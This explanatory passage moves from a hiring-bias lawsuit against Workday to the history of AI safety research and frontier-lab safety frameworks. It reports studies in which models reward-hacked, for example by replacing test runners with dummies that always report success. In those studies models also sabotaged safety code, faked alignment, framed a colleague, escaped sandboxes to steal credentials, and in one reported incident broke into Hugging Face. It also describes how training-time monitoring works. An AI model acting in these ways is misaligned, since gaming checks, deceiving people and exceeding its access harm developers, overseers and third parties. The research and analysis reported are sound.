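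On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of people who had joined the age claim. It also asked the court not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants. Workday described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, because its customers decide whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. It also argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored the people in the age group. The court will hear the request to break up the group on March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

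The case could affect far more applicants than an audit by a single employer, because more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. It also covers age and disability, which Local Law 144 leaves out, and the court can order a remedy. But after more than three years the parties are still arguing over who may sue together, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

An employer can escape New York City's law by saying that its software only advises, and Workday similarly argues in its defence that employers make the hiring decisions. Lawyers can at least question employers and Workday under oath and demand their records, which Wright and colleagues' students could not do. Burrows reports that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protections, so the federal government may help applicants less than before.

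## How worries about misaligned AI became a machine-learning research programme

The founders of AI safety warned about machines that did not yet exist, unlike the software New York's lawmakers regulated, which employers already used. Nobody could audit these future machines or measure their error rates.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the warning at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's best-known example, people give an extremely capable system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The goal does not protect the materials that people need to live. The system would tend to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, because both would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom argued that the same holds for almost any goal, so a small mistake in specifying one could be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)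 in California, is more pessimistic. Roytburg and Miller summarise Yudkowsky's view as the belief that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will cause human extinction.

This diagnosis explained how the harm would come about, but the resulting advice was to solve the problem of control before anyone built such a machine. A machine-learning researcher with a year to work on the problem could not tell from this advice where to begin or how to recognise progress.

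### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which restated worries about misaligned AI in terms other machine-learning researchers could use. They limited themselves to accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

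They described five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example, and suggested experiments for each.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Have a simulated agent move a block past vases in a new layout each time, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera because it earns rewards for seeing no mess | Let agents distort their own perceptions, and test whether they still pursue the real goal |
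| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because it cannot ask about every object | Show an agent its reward in only 10% of attempts, and see whether it learns almost as fast |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build a set of simulated worlds with varied but predictable dangers |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, and check whether it knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

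Amodei and colleagues also worked through possible solutions and their flaws. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing things too. The designer could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot is carrying a heavy box, doing nothing may mean dropping it. A graduate student could take up the problem from there without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

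Many of the experiments needed only simulated environments and training methods that the field already had, and researchers could judge the results by their usual standards. Some of the work could also have benefits beyond safety. Amodei and colleagues expected progress on scalable oversight to help with reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) in general.

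*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. Publication counts are consistent with this but do not prove it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the number published grew from 2016 onwards. It attributes the growth partly to the spread of deep learning, which would probably have increased interest in reliability even without the 2016 paper.

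The agenda also left things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what the technical framing misses. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where the design process went wrong, which leaves no obvious place for a decision like that of the British police chiefs, who went back to a biased face-matching threshold because forces wanted more leads.

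### Learning from human preferences

Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, soon worked on scalable oversight with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was about training systems on tasks such as scrambling an egg, where success is easy to recognise but a reward is hard to write down. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score in practice, so the team trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer.

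The method is a loop. The system acts in a simulated environment. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The researchers fit the reward model to all the choices made so far. The system then trains to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

To fit the reward model, the researchers need a link between rewards and choices. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

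*P*(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)].

If the two clips' total rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 50%. A one-point lead for clip 1 raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. When people choose a clip that the model rated lower, training adjusts the rewards to raise the predicted probability of that choice. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

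With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, without access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game *Enduro* but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*.

In the best-known experiment, nobody wrote a formula for the reward. The researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This was a demonstration, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by eye, but it showed that the method could teach a task its designers could recognise but not specify. The feedback was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons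 took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. GPT-3 had been trained to predict text, not to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected people's comparisons of different answers and used them to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

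One of the five problems led to a technique in a year and to a mass-market product in just over six years. However, the main measure of success was whether people liked the answers, and people can like wrong answers.

### What human feedback left unsolved

A system can exploit a reward model, just as it can exploit other measures. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the table-tennis game *Pong* when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. They recommended collecting new comparisons throughout training, which lets people correct such behaviour once they notice it, though it can be hard to notice. OpenAI's announcement of the method described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled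 the people judging the clips.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that human feedback is useful because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. That advantage disappears when a task is too difficult for the judge, so scalable oversight is still an open problem. Researchers are testing methods such as debate, in which one AI system challenges another's answer in front of a human judge.

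Companies now also train models on programming tasks with automatic rewards, usually for passing a set of tests. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, designed one environment so that no single trick would work on every task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS still found one, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

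Less capable models seem to discover such tricks less readily. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously.

The most capable models show signs of the problem. According to OpenAI, several frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what their grader would reward. Qi, Wright and colleagues, who studied the problem at Anthropic, write in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking.

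### Anthropic's study of November 2025

A model that cheats on a programming test does limited harm. Researchers worried more that rewarding it for cheating might also teach it to behave badly elsewhere. The precedent was "emergent misalignment", which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

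In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could have the same effect. They first taught a model about several hacks, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. One hack was to end a program with a success signal before any test could fail. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming environments that were vulnerable to these hacks and that Anthropic used to train its own products. Finally, they gave it tests unrelated to the training tasks.

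The model learned to hack and also became misaligned more broadly. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training based on human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it used software tools.

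The same study tested remedies, and both preventing the hacking and using more varied safety training worked. The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable for this task. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower. This is probably because models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that has permission to cheat can learn to do it without also learning to behave like a rule-breaker.

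Inoculation prompting is a workable intervention because a developer can apply it by adding a line to its training prompts and measure the result with the misalignment tests. It was also adopted quickly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used it in training its production models. The people who diagnosed the harm had an advantage over the researchers who studied the hospital algorithm, because they worked for the company that could fix it.

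### Attempts to repeat the result

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic keeps its models and training environments private. Several groups built their own versions using models that anyone can download. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built one at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, wrote a new environment from programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model can pass only by cheating.

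| Study | Models | Misalignment beyond hacking | Effect of inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Inconsistent, with average rates of up to 15% | Unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Almost none | Not tested |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Clear increase | Scores close to those of models that never hacked |

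The averages hide large differences between tests. In one test that Golechha and colleagues used, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. One model did so 65% of the time, but its rates on the other tests were below 6%.

Yudelson and Ivanov never told their models about the hacks, which may explain why they found so little misalignment. They suggest that documents about reward hacking could teach a model to see it as a single trait of a malicious character. Both of their models did become misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on examples of bad behaviour. OpenAI researchers had found similarly little misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Reward-hacking versions of two of the company's models showed some bad behaviour but scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so although reward hacking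 can evidently cause wider misalignment, it often doesn't.

Jose and Stastny provide stronger evidence about inoculation prompting than Golechha and colleagues, because they trained five models for each condition, while Golechha and colleagues trained one small model for each version of the prompt. In the smaller experiment, misalignment on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts, but this could be chance.

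Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged, so the documents seemed to have changed its views. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A developer who relied on what the model said about hacking would have expected it to be less misaligned than the others.

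Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious limit, which they call "conditional misalignment". Inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but badly when given a prompt that resembled the one used in training, even one with the opposite meaning. The same problem appeared after two other common fixes, diluting the bad examples with good ones and training on good examples afterwards. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples for GPT-4o, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code.

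These experiments used small sets of examples instead of large-scale reinforcement learning. The problem was also milder when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's training. Inoculation may therefore work better in production than in these experiments. Still, a developer could not rule out hidden misalignment from a good score on standard tests.

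Qi and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2025 study, then ran a larger experiment, training a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, including one based on a real incident reported by Hugging Face and OpenAI, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside computers to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. This difference makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the recent real incidents, though the researchers call this conclusion tentative.

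The model pursued high scores by harmful means but otherwise seemed aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, unlike the model in the 2025 study. Yudelson and Ivanov also saw essentially no bad behaviour where their models could not guess what would earn a reward. This makes the danger narrower than the 2025 results suggested, but also harder to detect. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary tests give little hint of a problem with their model. They advise developers to search training environments for flaws, monitor models during training, and use inoculation prompting for the hacks that get through. Nobody has published figures showing whether these measures have reduced harmful behaviour among models in public use.

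### MIRI's mathematical agenda

MIRI's researchers started from the same warning but doubted that experiments on existing systems would help much. In the institute's 2014 technical agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that nobody knew how to build a safe superintelligence even with unlimited computing power. They contrasted this with computer chess, where Claude Shannon described a method in 1950 that would play perfectly on an impossibly fast computer, and engineers later found ways to approximate it.

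The plan was for mathematicians to clear up basic confusions about reasoning and goals, and for developers to design systems around the resulting theory, so that the first superintelligent systems would reliably pursue the right goals. This could work only if the theory was ready before companies built such systems and applied to the kind of system they chose to build.

The agenda produced both positive and negative mathematical results. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They showed that no efficient betting strategy could win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Andrew Critch proved that programs with limited computing power can cooperate if they can read each other's code. In a 2015 paper on "corrigibility",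 Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept being switched off without giving it a reason to cause its own shutdown, but none of the candidates they examined fully worked.

None of these results became a standard part of how companies train models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues noted that MIRI worked on some of the same problems they did, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards, but more philosophically and with little attention to modern machine learning. Neural networks then became the dominant approach to AI. Developers of neural networks do not write down a goal for the finished system, so a theory of well-designed goals is difficult to apply.

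MIRI started a second line of research in 2017 and kept most of it private. By the end of 2020, its leaders had concluded that it was progressing too slowly. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come before research. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of more powerful systems. They had also seen officials and the public become more willing to discuss extreme risks during 2023. MIRI now campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence.

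### Whether researchers chose the right problems

MIRI's defenders reply that slow progress on the right problem is worth more than fast progress on an easier one. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky complained that most safety researchers choose problems they are sure they can make progress on, rather than the ones that would kill everyone. A method that works on a weak system could fail on a much more capable one, which might recognise a test and behave well until it no longer had to. Engineers normally learn from such failures, but they could not try again if a superintelligence escaped control.

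The literature gives this complaint some support. The largest group of papers in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dealt with noisy or unusual data, a familiar engineering problem. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would accept correction. The two reviewers see the emphasis on practical problems as a strength, because it links AI safety to older kinds of safety engineering. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out most company research and the online forums where MIRI's supporters publish, so the review probably understates work on the problems that worry Yudkowsky.

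The experiments on reward hacking support both sides. Qi and colleagues trained a model that looked safe on ordinary tests but would attack other people's computers, which is close to the failure Yudkowsky predicted. But researchers discovered this because they could study reward hacking in existing systems. Reward hacking was one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and ten years later it is a suspected cause of real attacks, so a tractable problem also turned out to be important. MIRI's agenda offered no comparable way to measure whether its work made any system safer.

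The disagreement depends on whether lessons from today's models will apply to far more capable ones. Researchers can test this one generation at a time, as they did when they went from GPT-3 to models that write software, but such experiments cannot rule out a sudden change at a level of ability that no system has yet reached.

Some critics within AI safety argue that alignment research sped up the race to build advanced AI, which it was supposed to make safer. GPT-3 was awkward to use, and training on human preferences helped turn it into a product that attracted a huge number of users and a lot of investment. They think the technique brought dangerous systems closer while solving only the problems that would have put off customers.

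Christiano answered this charge in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). He argued that companies would have found ways to make language models useful without RLHF, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder problems. OpenAI's history supports the first point. Before it used human preferences to train the InstructGPT models described in 2022, it offered customers earlier versions trained only on examples of good answers. But people preferred the later models, so RLHF probably did speed up commercial progress somewhat. Nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe how the industry would have developed without it.

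Another reason companies adopted human feedback so readily is that customers preferred the products made with it. A New York employer that published a bias audit, by contrast, risked giving evidence to people who might sue.

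## From warnings of catastrophe to company safety rules and laws

Developers had more to gain from human feedback than from rules that could delay a product or stop them from training it. But since 2023 several leading developers have written such rules for themselves, and legislators in Europe and the United States have made parts of them compulsory.

The rules respond to the warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either by escaping human control, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, or by helping someone build a biological weapon. Nobody knew when a model would become that dangerous, so the rules are conditional. A developer tests its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for specific dangerous abilities. If a model has one, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place before going further. A published set of these rules is called a safety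 framework.

### The 2023 proposal

The idea took shape in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. It credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, who had earlier helped develop training on human preferences.

METR wanted each developer to state which model abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it would then need, and how it would test for those abilities in time. The developer would also have to be prepared to pause if the protections were not ready, and to let outsiders check that it was following its commitments.

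According to METR, the developer of a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would need to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also need enough security to prevent theft of the model's parameters, known as its weights, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions. A developer that can't block the help should not deploy the model, even internally, and one that can't secure the weights should stop building models with such abilities until its security improves.

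People who disagreed about the danger could accept the same rule, since development would stop only if tests found something alarming. An October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, made this case to supporters of a general pause in AI development, whose open letters had attracted wide attention that year. The essay, by a former MIRI researcher who had joined Anthropic, welcomed their campaign but argued that it lacked a coherent policy and that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) offered a concrete one.

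METR's proposal specified who should act and when, but it depended on tests that barely existed. METR warned that the tests might miss early signs of danger or raise constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

Another worry was that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. METR therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

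### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's release of its Astra model in 2026 shows how a threshold works in practice. In its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework's highest danger level is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

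On August 7, 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this was enough under the framework to require the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that over the next eleven days the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved software tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring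 added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Many research tasks involving Astra stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Only a handful of partners got the most advanced cybersecurity functions, Fortune (2026) reported.

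The rule worked as written, in that a test result led to new safeguards before the release. The process took 27 days. OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the results, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough. It told the White House about the delay, but a White House official described even that as voluntary.

### From company promises to laws

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

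Nobody could penalise a company that broke these promises. Three later measures have legal force behind them.

| Measure | Who it binds | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The companies that signed | Publish a framework, and halt if a risk stays intolerable | None | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce severe risks, report to the EU's AI Office on each model, and report serious incidents | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties under the Act since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
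| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Large developers, similarly defined | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

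These measures grew out of the companies' own policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes those policies as a foundation for all three. METR had hoped that voluntary rules would give regulators a tested model to copy, and that part of its plan worked.

The American laws mostly require companies to disclose their rules and obey them. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it leaves each developer to set its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, which banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor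 Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the new requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also covers SB 53 compliance in a separate document. A company could therefore break its better-known voluntary policy without breaking the law.

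The European code is more demanding. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can challenge those criteria. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce the same kinds of risk.

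### The promise to halt development

A promise to stop training or deploying a model is the most demanding part of a safety framework, and Anthropic's has changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. If the company could not apply them immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised to pause the training of any equally capable model until the security measures were ready.

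The promise had an exception. If a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained,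 or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. In any other case it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not have to.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for future models also seemed impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the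 purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the cautious one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes, in which rivals race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

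Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no such commitment from an AI developer is worth anything. The exception in the old policy makes the charge of broken commitments a little less severe, because Anthropic had never promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Still, the new policy is substantially weaker, because the old one required Anthropic to stop unless a rival had behaved dangerously, whereas the new one lets it continue unless one of two unusual conditions holds.

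Other parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge when it considers those risks significant. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other companies already impose, its board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them.

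OpenAI loosened its rules earlier, in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model it judged to pose more than a "medium" risk. The revised framework allowed it to release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI acted more strictly in 2026 than that revision suggested. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, that developers should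 have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. It was still working on a framework to turn this principle into rules.

### Effects on safeguards and releases

The best-documented effect of a framework on a product is Anthropic's protection against weapons misuse. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated these safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic says that the framework led it to build stronger protections than it otherwise would have, and that some other companies have since added similar classifiers.

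That is the company's own account, and nobody can know what it would have done without the policy. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might have led to the same classifiers. But the policy set a standard before the model existed, which made it harder for managers to postpone the work until after launch.

OpenAI's training pause is harder to attribute to the framework, because only one of the company's two stated reasons, the evidence about Astra, involved a framework threshold. The other was a breach in July, when another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The restrictions on Astra's cybersecurity functions resulted more clearly from the framework. OpenAI acknowledged that they would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). They also limited what the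 company could sell in defensive cybersecurity, which it regards as an important source of revenue.

The July breach exposed a gap in the rules. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the level that requires stronger safeguards during development, so the model responsible for the breach had not reached that level. OpenAI, quoted by Axios, said that tests after the breach suggested its safeguards for public products would have prevented it, but the company had not applied them to the model under test. Anthropic later found that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations.

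Researchers cannot directly measure whether the frameworks have made a catastrophe less likely, because none has occurred and a year without one does not prove safety. They can only measure intermediate steps, such as how often a classifier blocks a dangerous request or how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Even these measurements are difficult. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

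### Vague thresholds and self-assessment

Critics object that a developer can interpret its thresholds as it likes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, praised the clearer structure but argued that the framework committed OpenAI to little because it did not specify how confident the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

Safety thresholds are hard to define precisely. Anthropic says its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If the effective scale of AI training previously grew ninefold each year, it would now have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The company must also find it plausible that automation is substantially responsible, rather than extra staff or computing power. In July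 2026 it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools had greatly accelerated research but other obstacles had kept overall progress steady.

The tests leave room for judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But it acknowledged that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work instead of relying on the tests alone.

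A second objection is that companies judge their own compliance and can change the rules afterwards. Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety rules found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained, plausibly, that the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests, but no outsider had to approve the change. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a company has the capacity to assess itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it.

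Defenders reply that rigid rules would be worse while the science is so immature. A developer that had to follow a test written in 2023 might miss a danger nobody had anticipated, or stop work over an ability that turned out to be harmless. Defenders also point out that outside scrutiny is increasing. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.

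The strong case for flexible tests does not justify giving the developer the final word on the results. Anthropic must seek a full external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the risk report omits important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release, because the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

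### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may now decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this conduct a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct.

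OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. The first argument may help OpenAI little if the court finds that the whole industry has been careless, but the reports and safeguards could affect what changes a judge considers necessary.

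A public nuisance claim does not depend on whether OpenAI followed its own framework, so if Bonta wins, developers could be liable for inadequate safeguards even when they have met their published thresholds. Giving up profits could also cost them far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53. But the claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive might lead companies to protect themselves by promising less.

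## Social media feeds that maximise engagement

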